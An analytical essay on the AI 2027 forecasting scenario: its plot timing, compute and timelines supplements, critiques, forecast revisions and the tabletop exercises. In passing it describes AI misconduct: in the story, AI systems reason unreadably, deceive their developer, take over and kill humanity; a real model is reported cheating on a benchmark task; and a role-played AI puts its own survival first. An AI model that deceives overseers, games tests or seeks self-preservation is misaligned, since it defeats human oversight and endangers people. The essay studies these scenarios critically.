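In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI researchers make two major advances in March 2027. One lets a model reason in long strings of numbers, which humans can't read, instead of words. The other lets it learn repeatedly from its own slower, more careful work. The company uses both to build Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The scenario leaves out how long each advance took and which attempts failed.

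This at least fits the premise, since AI is doing the research. The October chapter is harder to accept, because most of its events depend on people. A whistleblower leaks the memo, and Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, backs off after employees protest, and sets up the oversight committee, which then hears both sides and votes. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also spends October vetting several dozen outside researchers, building a lie detector for AI, shutting down Agent-4 and training its replacement. Governments sometimes move quickly in a crisis, but in this chapter nearly all of them do so at once.

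In a few places, the authors seem to forget how short their chapters are. In April, OpenBrain learns more about Agent-3 "after months of testing", although the model only appeared in March. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version to the public, and in the same chapter people are playing polished video games that took a month to make. In the November chapter of the *AI 2027* race ending, the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, but it voted in October. Moving a few events would fix these small slips, but they suggest that the authors pictured human institutions working at a more ordinary speed than the chapter headings allow.

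### Where the endings stop

In the race ending, the time steps get longer just as the AI systems are at their fastest. One chapter covers all of 2028, although by the middle of that year the copies of Agent-5 have been through the equivalent of a century in six months. Chapters would have covered days or hours if research speed alone set their length, but by then humans have few decisions left to make. The authors write that December 2027 was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

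Stopping there would have left readers with the characters in a cheerful holiday season and a booming economy. Kokotajlo already regretted ending his 2021 essay before the dramatic part. The AI systems also have a reason to wait. Lifland explained to Filan that the systems want to be almost certain they can survive without people, so they first build an economy of robots and factories. They release biological weapons in mid-2030, and the story ends soon afterwards with a brief look ahead to 2035, when no humans are left.

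The slowdown ending keeps to monthly chapters for another year, probably because people still have choices to make. They negotiate with China, argue over who may use AI in an election campaign, and vote in November 2028. After the election, the authors cover 2029 and 2030 in one chapter each. The story ends with rockets launching, and leaves open whether the committee that controls the AI systems will hand its power back to democratic institutions or keep it for good. The authors describe how each could happen.

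*AI 2027* says in its closing discussion that the main power struggle would most likely have taken place back in 2028, the year it narrates almost month by month. In the September chapter, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AI systems, and he avoids giving details. So the most detailed part of this ending probably skips its most important event. Admitting ignorance here is reasonable, but a reader could easily take the monthly chapters for a fuller account than they are.

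### Footnotes, boxes and the side panel

AI 2027 puts much of its reasoning outside the story, in expandable boxes for definitions, technical explanations and doubts. The theft of Agent-2, for example, takes up only a few sentences in the February 2027 chapter. In a box, the authors explain that the thieves use an employee's credentials to copy the model from about 25 servers in less than two hours. Each server leaks roughly 4% of the model, in a chunk of around 100 gigabytes, and the thieves limit each one to about one gigabyte a second to avoid a major spike in traffic. This detail lets readers check the plan, which they couldn't do from the chapter alone. For instance, all 25 servers sending at that rate would use about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity, which sounds like a spike unless the thieves stagger the transfers.

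Other boxes mark the steps that the authors are unsure about, which Kokotajlo had failed to do in 2021. In the March 2027 chapter, they write that, as far as they know, no leading company had yet put unreadable reasoning into its best models. They add that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still thought mostly in honest English, people could notice bad aims much more easily, and the story would be importantly different and more optimistic. Much of the story therefore depends on the assumption that AI reasoning becomes unreadable, and someone who reads only the main text won't learn how doubtful that is.

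Some of the most testable claims in *AI 2027* are in its footnotes. In the mid 2025 chapter, the authors say that new AI assistants are more advanced than earlier ones such as OpenAI's Operator. In a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, they predict that agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, compared with 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled person. But a footnote is a poor place for an important caveat. The warning about median dates was in the first footnote, and the authors repeated it near the top of the page in November 2025.

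The side panel in *AI 2027* shows figures that change as the reader scrolls, which Kokotajlo advertised in his launch post as a "sliding dashboard". It lets the authors give dozens of numbers without interrupting the plot, and it lets readers compare them. At the end of 2026, for example, AI in the United States draws 33 of the 38 gigawatts that AI uses worldwide. The figures are barely consistent, if at all, because that leaves only five gigawatts for every other country, and China alone has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and runs some of it on older chips.

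Lifland told Filan that the team could also adjust the computing figures after writing the scenario without changing much else. But moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes.

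## The research supplements and how much of the story came from them

The team published five research supplements with the scenario, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credited them with turning a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", and complained that many people had missed them. On the AI 2027 website, the team more modestly offers the timelines supplement as a reason to think it plausible that AI will outdo human coders by 2027.

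A calculation can show that a date is plausible even if the date was chosen some other way, so it matters which numbers in the story came from the supplements and which were already there.

### Computing power

The computing figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which counts the world's AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. Dean estimated that the world had the equivalent of about 10 million H100s in March 2025, and he expected 100 million by the end of 2027.

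Two trends multiply to give this growth of about 2.25 times a year. A chip of a given size gets about 1.35 times faster each year, and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area. For the second figure, Dean thought the supply of chips would be limited by fast memory and the packaging that connects memory to processor. He thought silicon would not run short first, because in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. He expected memory and packaging capacity to double every year, but lowered his estimate to 1.65 times because newer designs are harder to make.

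He also expected the leading company's share of the world's computing power to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to about 20% three years later. A reader can use these numbers to reproduce the size of a training run. While OpenBrain trains Agent-1, from July 2025 to February 2026, the world has 18 million H100-equivalents. OpenBrain uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of its share to training, or about 650,000. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies get perhaps 30% of that in practice. Over eight months, or 21 million seconds, the total is about 4×10²⁷ operations, which is the figure given for Agent-1 in the story.

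Kokotajlo later said that the team imported the compute results directly into the scenario, starting with a first version in early 2024. That fits the story's training runs and OpenBrain's $40 billion computing bill for 2026. Other numbers don't match. Dean has OpenBrain earning $45 billion in 2026, while the story's side panel has $35 billion. He also has it running 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027, at 230 tokens (word fragments) a second, while the story has 200,000 copies of Agent-3. The gap in total output is smaller because the story's fewer copies run faster. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts their speed at about 400 tokens a second, which gives a total of about 80 million tokens a second, compared with Dean's 69 million.

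Dean labels each part of his supplement by how much to trust it. He calls the parts on chip production and on who gets the chips "uncertain but informed", and says they are relatively independent of the story. He labels his breakdown of how a company divides its computing among tasks a best guess. He also calls the part on running AI researchers "uncertain but informed", but it takes much of its content from the plot. It assumes an intelligence explosion, so it can't be evidence for one. For example, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable, because AI researchers have made the algorithms so much more efficient.

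The production forecast is the most solid trend extrapolation in the project. It starts from measured growth rates and adjusts them for known bottlenecks and announced plans. It would make sense even to someone who rejected the rest of the story. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a separate scenario, draws heavily on it.

### Extending METR's trend

Extrapolation is harder when the quantity is an AI's ability. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading company will have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that codes 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is efficient enough that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. In the story, Agent-3 reaches this level in March 2027. A box in AI 2027 defends the date mainly by arguing that, if growth in the length of tasks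 AIs can complete keeps speeding up, AIs could by then succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years.

The trend comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. From 2024 the doubling time was closer to three and a half months, though that estimate rests on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

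Ten doublings multiply 15 minutes by 1,024, which gives 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. If the doubling time stays constant at 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months, so AI reaches 256 hours around December 2028.

But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Both gave a 10% chance that the trend would slow down. If the doublings do speed up, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The first *n* doublings together take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ten doublings take 29 months, so AI reaches that point in August 2027.

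| 80% time horizon | Doublings needed | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each is 10% shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | January 2027 | September 2026 | 4 months |
| 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 | 16 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | March 2028 | 3 years |

These dates are calculated from 1 March 2025, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. The curves stay close for the first five doublings, so a forecaster looking at early data can't easily tell them apart.

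The last two rows are the forecasters' own targets. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half on METR's tasks. Lifland said ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He believed an AI that could do six months of real work would probably be good enough, but he set a higher bar on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog later pointed out that ten years is about as much actual programming as a software engineer does in a career. Depending on the choice of curve and target, the date ranges from August 2027 to April 2031, and nobody had the data in 2025 to settle either choice.

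The full model adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release. It also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way, and runs many simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027.

The simple extrapolation is much too slow to support the claim in the story's box. With shrinking doubling times, it gives a horizon of about 38 hours, or one working week, in March 2027. Starting with a doubling time of four months and making each doubling 15% shorter than the last would give about 2.3 working years by then. Otherwise, the extra speed has to come from AI's help with research.

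### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on a second method, which he and Jurkovic call benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as writing scripts to train models. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because models could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. The best score at the time was around 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that AI would reach 1.5, roughly what the best human could score in eight hours, sometime in 2026.

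An AI that scored 1.5 still couldn't replace an engineer, because the test gives it a small, self-contained problem and feedback on how well it is doing. So Lifland and Jurkovic listed the differences between the test and the job. They estimated how many months each difference would take to overcome at the 2024 rate of progress, and asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch to do the same.

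| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
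| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, though adding medians gives only a rough total. The model then shortens these times on the assumption that AI will speed up research as it improves. The resulting medians were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Some of the entries rest on very little evidence. For vague goals, Lifland guessed three ranges and multiplied them together. He reported that o3-mini calculated the result as roughly 0.8 to 45 months, thought this seemed about right, and used it. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to avoid it.

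A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the method itself because people are bad at saying what a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones on the list. One reply there is that although this has happened before, as when some people thought mastering chess would require general intelligence, people could usually see that earlier benchmarks were a long way from AGI. The last row of the table is the forecasters' allowance for gaps they hadn't thought of, with estimates ranging from three to fifteen months.

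### From coder to superintelligence

The takeoff supplement covers the story from March 2027 onwards and supports its one-year takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the period into three steps. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the best researcher's whole job, including choosing what to study, faster and in many copies. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than any human researcher, and a *superintelligence* is vastly better than any human at every mental task. For each step, they estimate how long people would need without AI's help, then divide that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier.

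| Step | Time for humans alone | Multiplier during the step | End of step in the model | End of step in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

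In the second step, the multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work gets done, which is equivalent to a steady multiplier of about 64. At that rate, 19 years of work takes about three and a half months.

The result therefore depends on the multipliers, and the authors had little to base them on. They tried three ways of estimating the 25. First, they listed everything a superhuman researcher would speed up and multiplied the factors, which gave 417, but they set this aside because it felt too high. Second, they imagined human researchers working 30 times faster with the same computing power, estimated from informal polls that this would make progress seven times faster, and adjusted for having more and better researchers who all think alike. That gave 26. Third, they used a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, which gave 24 after adjustments.

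Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the last two agreed so well. But both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. They got this factor by asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The method they rejected for giving 417 is a version of the one behind the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, and they mention this as a reason the 5 might be too high.

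Other researchers disagree mostly about whether improvements would keep coming. Economists who model this use a number called *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement speeds up the next enough, and slows if *r* is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The takeoff supplement's estimates imply an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds influenced the project, had guessed 2 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put it near or below 1, because research also needs data and computing power for experiments.

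Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mostly measures how much cheaper it gets to build an AI with a given ability, which they think misses abilities that older methods could never have reached, however much was spent. Their analogy is Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, who wouldn't match the best chess programs even if he studied for a billion years. They may be right that Davidson's measure leaves something out, but the analogy doesn't show how much, and the difference between 1.2 and 4 is enormous here. Their own 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the one-year takeoff is a very uncertain median.

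### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the timelines model. One objection was that the curve on which each doubling is shorter than the last responds too little to METR's measurements, which the forecast is supposed to be based on. The doublings on that curve can never add up to more than 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around December 2028 almost regardless of where it starts. If the best AI of March 2025 could only do tasks that take a person one second, rather than 15 minutes, the curve would reach the ten-year horizon only about five months later, compared with nearly four years later if the doubling time were constant.

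Lifland had partly answered this in May, when he revised the model after suggestions from Peter Johnson. He wrote in an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic that if AI could only do very short tasks, it was also less likely that doubling times had begun to shrink. In the revised model, the probability that they have begun to shrink starts lower and rises as the horizon grows. This deals with the one-second case, but it relies on an added schedule of probabilities that Lifland chose by judgement.

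He and Jurkovic also argued for the shape on the grounds that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That is plausible, though they admitted it might not carry over to AI, and it doesn't justify the 10% figure in particular. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the ten-year horizon would arrive in June 2029 instead of March 2028.

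The supplement also wrongly counted the shrinking delay between training and releasing models as further evidence that progress was speeding up. The shrinking delay points the other way, because while releases catch up with what companies have internally, public models will seem to improve faster than the technology really does. The team accepted titotal's point, and the supplement now marks the argument as mistaken.

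The team also conceded that a graph it had posted on Twitter didn't closely match the model's typical trajectory in runs where a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This was embarrassing, since far more people see a graph than read a supplement. In December 2025 the team replaced the curve in AI 2027 with an actual trajectory from the model and explained that it had generated the original incorrectly. It conceded less about RE-Bench. It agreed that the forecast for that test fitted badly with the time horizon trend and that dropping the test might be better, but it still thought that fitting a curve with a guessed maximum score was better than fitting none.

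The corrections moved the dates much later. Lifland's May revision pushed his median back by 18 months for the first method, to February 2029, and by 15 months for the second, to March 2030. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. The supplement's code also had a bug, reported in December, in how it handled AI's growing help with research. In one example, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. The bug alone made the model's median about nine months too early.

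On 31 December 2025 the team published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which covers timelines and takeoff in one calculation. Its new first milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is easier to picture than the earlier standard of 30 times as many copies at 30 times the speed.

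The new model still used METR's time horizons, but now to estimate how much *effective compute* (computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) the Automated Coder would need. It projected the growth of effective compute separately. A slowdown in chip spending or a shortage of researchers therefore delays the milestone, which makes more sense than a horizon that doubles on schedule regardless of spending. The model gave later dates than its predecessor, mainly because it projected that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had revised the model again. The new dates were slightly earlier, and the group was somewhat more confident in them.

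### What fed the story

The scenario's plot stayed the same through all of these revisions. Kokotajlo explained why in an online discussion, after he and Lifland had tried to reconstruct what had influenced what. One commenter had said that the supplements didn't generate the story in any meaningful sense, and another had compared the timelines model to the rough estimate a blogger makes to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought the second description was closer but still understated the work. He said the team had written the story and the supplements in parallel and edited both for months as its views changed.

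Only the compute supplement's results went directly into the story. The year came from Kokotajlo's own median at the time, which he based on arguments about training AI agents and on a "very crude, handwavy version" of the gaps method. The finished timelines model served mostly as a check. For takeoff, the practice draft used a simplified form of Davidson's model. Later work on the takeoff supplement determined which milestones the story would feature and their multipliers, but Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't remember how far it had changed the pace. They were still adjusting the takeoff model just before publication, after they had fixed the story's dates, so superintelligence arrives four months earlier in the story than in the model. The security supplement confirmed that the theft of Agent-2 was likely and informed some details, and an early version of the goals supplement shaped what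 the AI systems want.

The documents still contain inconsistencies from this parallel editing. In the timelines supplement, Lifland estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress 8.5 times, and Jurkovic estimates 5.5. The takeoff supplement puts the figure at 5, and in the story Agent-3 achieves a speedup of 4. These are all reasonable guesses at a very uncertain number, but nobody reconciled them.

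The timelines model was too easy a test for the scenario's date. Lifland's 80% range from the gaps method ran from 2025 to after 2050, so a story set in 2026 or 2040 would also have passed. Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 implausible. He probably means it, but a model with such wide ranges was unlikely to rule out 2027.

The people who ran the check also knew what answer to expect. Someone who already thinks 2027 is likely has little reason to look for bugs when the program returns a date near 2027. FutureSearch's forecasters, who hadn't written the plot, gave much later dates, with a median of 2032 from the gaps method and 2033 after accounting for other factors. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch attributed the extra year mainly to possible government intervention, trouble at the leading companies, and companies not making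 superhuman coders their top priority.

For the same reason, titotal's critique weakens the supplement more than the story. It removes one argument for 2027 but doesn't show that the year was wrong. Alexander's description of the supplements would have encouraged readers to believe the date because a model seemed to produce it, and those who did should have become less confident. Readers who relied on Kokotajlo's judgement instead had about as much reason to believe the date as before.

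## Why the story is set in 2027 when its authors expected later dates

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, none of its authors had a median date of 2027 for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten at the launch that the others, including himself, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

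In that history, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The story reaches AGI in the second half of 2027, about a year before Kokotajlo's median forecast and four years before Lifland's. Lifland's median for an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, was 2030, three years after Agent-3 reaches it in the story.

The authors were sometimes imprecise about which event their dates referred to. Alexander described 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion". When Filan asked about superintelligence, Lifland answered that Kokotajlo's median at the start of the project had been 2027 for AGI and perhaps 2030 for superintelligence. If Lifland remembers correctly, the story's last milestone, superintelligence in December 2027, was earlier than Kokotajlo's median for it from the first draft onwards.

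### How the year stayed at 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, so the team set the story in that year when it began the first draft in January 2024. The next month, he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then.

Lifland wrote most of that draft, and his median at the time was 2038. He later said in a forum discussion that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. He added that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between their views, but hadn't really considered it because he found 2027 plausible enough.

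In February 2025, less than two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He said the main reason was the benchmarks and gaps argument in the timelines supplement. He suspected that he found it convincing because he had already seen progress slow in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

The team considered setting the story a year later but decided against it. Kokotajlo said a rewrite would have taken a lot of time without really changing any of the implications. Alexander said it "would be annoying to change". They recorded the new median in the first footnote, and Kokotajlo also mentioned it in a short post, on Twitter and in a press interview. Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

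The point about time is convincing, but the one about implications is less so. If every event came a year later, somebody would leak the Agent-4 memo in October 2028, a few weeks before a presidential election. An administration in its last months would then have to decide whether to keep using the model. The world would also have more than twice as many AI chips, by the team's own forecast. The authors would have had to rethink the politics of the most important chapter. That extra work explains why they didn't want to change the dates, but it also suggests that the delay would have mattered.

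### How the most likely year can come before the median

The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. According to the AI Futures Project, one reason for such a tail is that computing power and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their recent rates. If AGI doesn't arrive in the next few years, progress will therefore probably slow, and the remaining probability will be spread thinly over later years.

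An invented example shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster describes the wait for AGI with a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative but can be very large. Its two parameters are the median wait *m*, here five years, and σ, a measure of the forecaster's uncertainty, here 0.9.

| Summary of the forecast | Formula | Wait | Date |
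|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | m × e^(−σ²) | 2.2 years | Mid-2027 |
| Median | m | 5 years | April 2030 |
| Mean | m × e^(σ²/2) | 7.5 years | Late 2032 |

This forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI had a 75% chance of coming later. The 12 months around the mode contain only about 13% of the probability. Calendar year 2028 has about 12%, so 2027 is only slightly more likely.

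The mode also moves when the forecaster becomes more or less certain. If the median stays at five years but σ falls to 0.5, the mode moves to early 2029. If σ rises to 1.2, it moves to mid-2026. Always setting stories at the mode would therefore be strange, because a forecaster who became less sure of the date would have to set the story earlier.

Real forecasts had much the same shape. One early reader noticed that the crowd forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites, peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would go more slowly in about four out of five cases. Alexander's description fits the invented forecaster well, who gives an 82% chance that AGI comes after the mode.

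### The case for telling the early story

A forum commenter defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone might expect a project to take six months but list steps that add up to only four, leaving two months for delays they can't identify in advance. A story also consists of steps, so to move the date from 2027 to 2031, the authors would have had to add particular setbacks, such as a war over Taiwan or a shortage of training data, each unlikely on its own.

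The critic replied, correctly, that a plan without delays describes things going faster than expected. The planning argument explains why setting the story in 2027 makes it simpler, but the six-month estimate is still the better guide to when the project will be finished.

Lifland gave Filan a better argument for keeping the early dates together, although he was explaining the forecast rather than defending the setting. He thinks an early start and a fast takeoff tend to go together. If AI automates coding within a year, coding needed less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people thought, and the remaining steps to superintelligence probably need less too. So a good 2031 story would have needed a slower takeoff, with more time for governments to react, as well as later dates.

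The early and fast case also leaves people the least time to prepare. Alexander wrote that the team didn't feel safe ruling it out, and people routinely prepare for disasters that are much less likely than one in four. This is a reason to warn people about 2027, but *AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal, and its introduction calls the scenario the authors' "best guess". Many readers would take that to mean the date by which the authors expected AGI, rather than the single most likely year.

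In the forum discussion, Lifland said that using the mode seemed fine to him if it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were transparent about it. In the invented example, the mode is at the 18th percentile, just inside that range. With σ at 1.2, it would be at about the 12th, outside the range. The authors gave percentiles in their supplements and acknowledged their uncertainty several times in the scenario, so the charge that they hid their beliefs is unfair. Still, far more people would see the year in the title than the medians in a footnote.

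### The title

The authors could have changed the title much more easily than the plot. Kokotajlo recalled that he originally preferred "What 2027 looks like", after his 2021 essay, and that his second choice was "What superintelligence looks like". Discussions with others convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". The team then surveyed its members about the name, though even the superintelligence option came with a web address that included 2027. Lifland has said that the team didn't explicitly consider how well the idea would spread when choosing the year. That consideration may have mattered more for the title, since there are few other reasons to want a short one.

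Some readers who took AI risk seriously disliked the choice of 2027. One said that picking the most likely year still felt "a bit disingenuous", and worried that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss the authors as people who were always wrong. Another critic, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, said the choice of title sacrificed credibility for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had complained before the launch.

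A third commenter thought the year in the title wouldn't matter. If AI progress by the end of 2027 is great enough that nobody thinks AI is on track to stay a "normal technology", the commenter expected nobody to hold the title against the authors. If it isn't, the commenter thought calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. The first prediction is probably too generous. AI could be advancing very quickly with AGI still two or three years away, roughly as the authors' own medians suggested, and someone who remembers only the title may well think they were wrong.

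2027 was a reasonable year for the story but a poor choice for the title. A title without a year would have drawn somewhat less attention, but the authors would not have had to spend the next year and a half explaining a footnote.

### How later forecasts became a retreat

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians later over the rest of 2025. In November, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, the team added its note about modal and median dates to the introduction of AI 2027.

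At the end of December, the team published its new timelines model, and within about a week several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had backed down. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Guardian used almost the same headline. The subheading of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and to reach superintelligence in 2034.

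The AI Futures Project listed the mistakes in this coverage. Several articles compared the old modal year with a result from the new model that was close to a median, so part of the apparent delay was the difference between a mode and a median. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several also attributed the model's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings, as explained in a note on the website. An automated coder in the early 2030s matches Lifland's median of early 2032, but Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The team later made Kokotajlo's settings the default and conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or new mode very prominently.

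The table compares like with like. All the dates are medians for AGI in the sense given above.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

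The last row subtracts the year and a half by which the team said its medians had moved. If "2028" means the middle of 2028, which is how the team plots such answers, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The reporters were right that the forecasts had got later, but a reader who compared the story's superintelligence in December 2027 with the 2034 date in TechCentral.ie would have thought the change was six years or more.

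### The 2026 forecasts

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements from METR suggested that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

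Their August forecasts were slightly earlier again. By then the AI Futures Project had added two ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. He also guessed that the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

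Kokotajlo was struck that all the methods gave similar dates. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing its inputs, but admits that it may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views. Brendan Halstead, a colleague giving his own forecast for the first time, found the model too confident. It gave him a probability of 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

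In the same update, the team decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, although some forecasters had assumed none. So the medians from different years aren't all based on quite the same assumption, and anyone who expects governments to intervene should expect later dates than these.

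Kokotajlo also calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. He moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for this.

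## The tabletop exercises used to test the plot

The team's forecasts can leave governments out, and have since 2026, but a story in which officials vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 must include them. No trend line shows what a president would do on learning that an AI might be deceiving the company that built it. For questions like this, the authors used a *tabletop exercise*, a role-play in which people take the parts of companies, governments and AI systems and decide what each does next.

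### How a game runs

According to the AI Futures Project, a game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It starts at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. China has stolen the coder's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is running its own copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides.

The authors start there because their predictions become much less reliable after that month, and players can act out what governments might do next. But players must accept the coder and the theft as given, so a game can't show whether either is likely.

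Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes an exercise he joined after the scenario came out in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people sat around a conference table. Two played the US President and his chief of staff, one man played the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which AI improved at the pace of *AI 2027*. The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, so players in a game that keeps to its dates get only about three rounds before then.

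A facilitator from the team guides the game and decides the outcomes of the players' moves, using dice for some of the uncertain ones. The facilitator has to improvise a lot. One player, whose game lasted more than six hours, wanted a faithful response to people's creative strategies but felt the facilitator only had time for quick decisions.

Dice also determine the AI's goals. Adler rolled at the start and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. In other games, the AI player has drawn from a range of goals, including good, bad and mixed ones. The other players may not know which goals the AI has.

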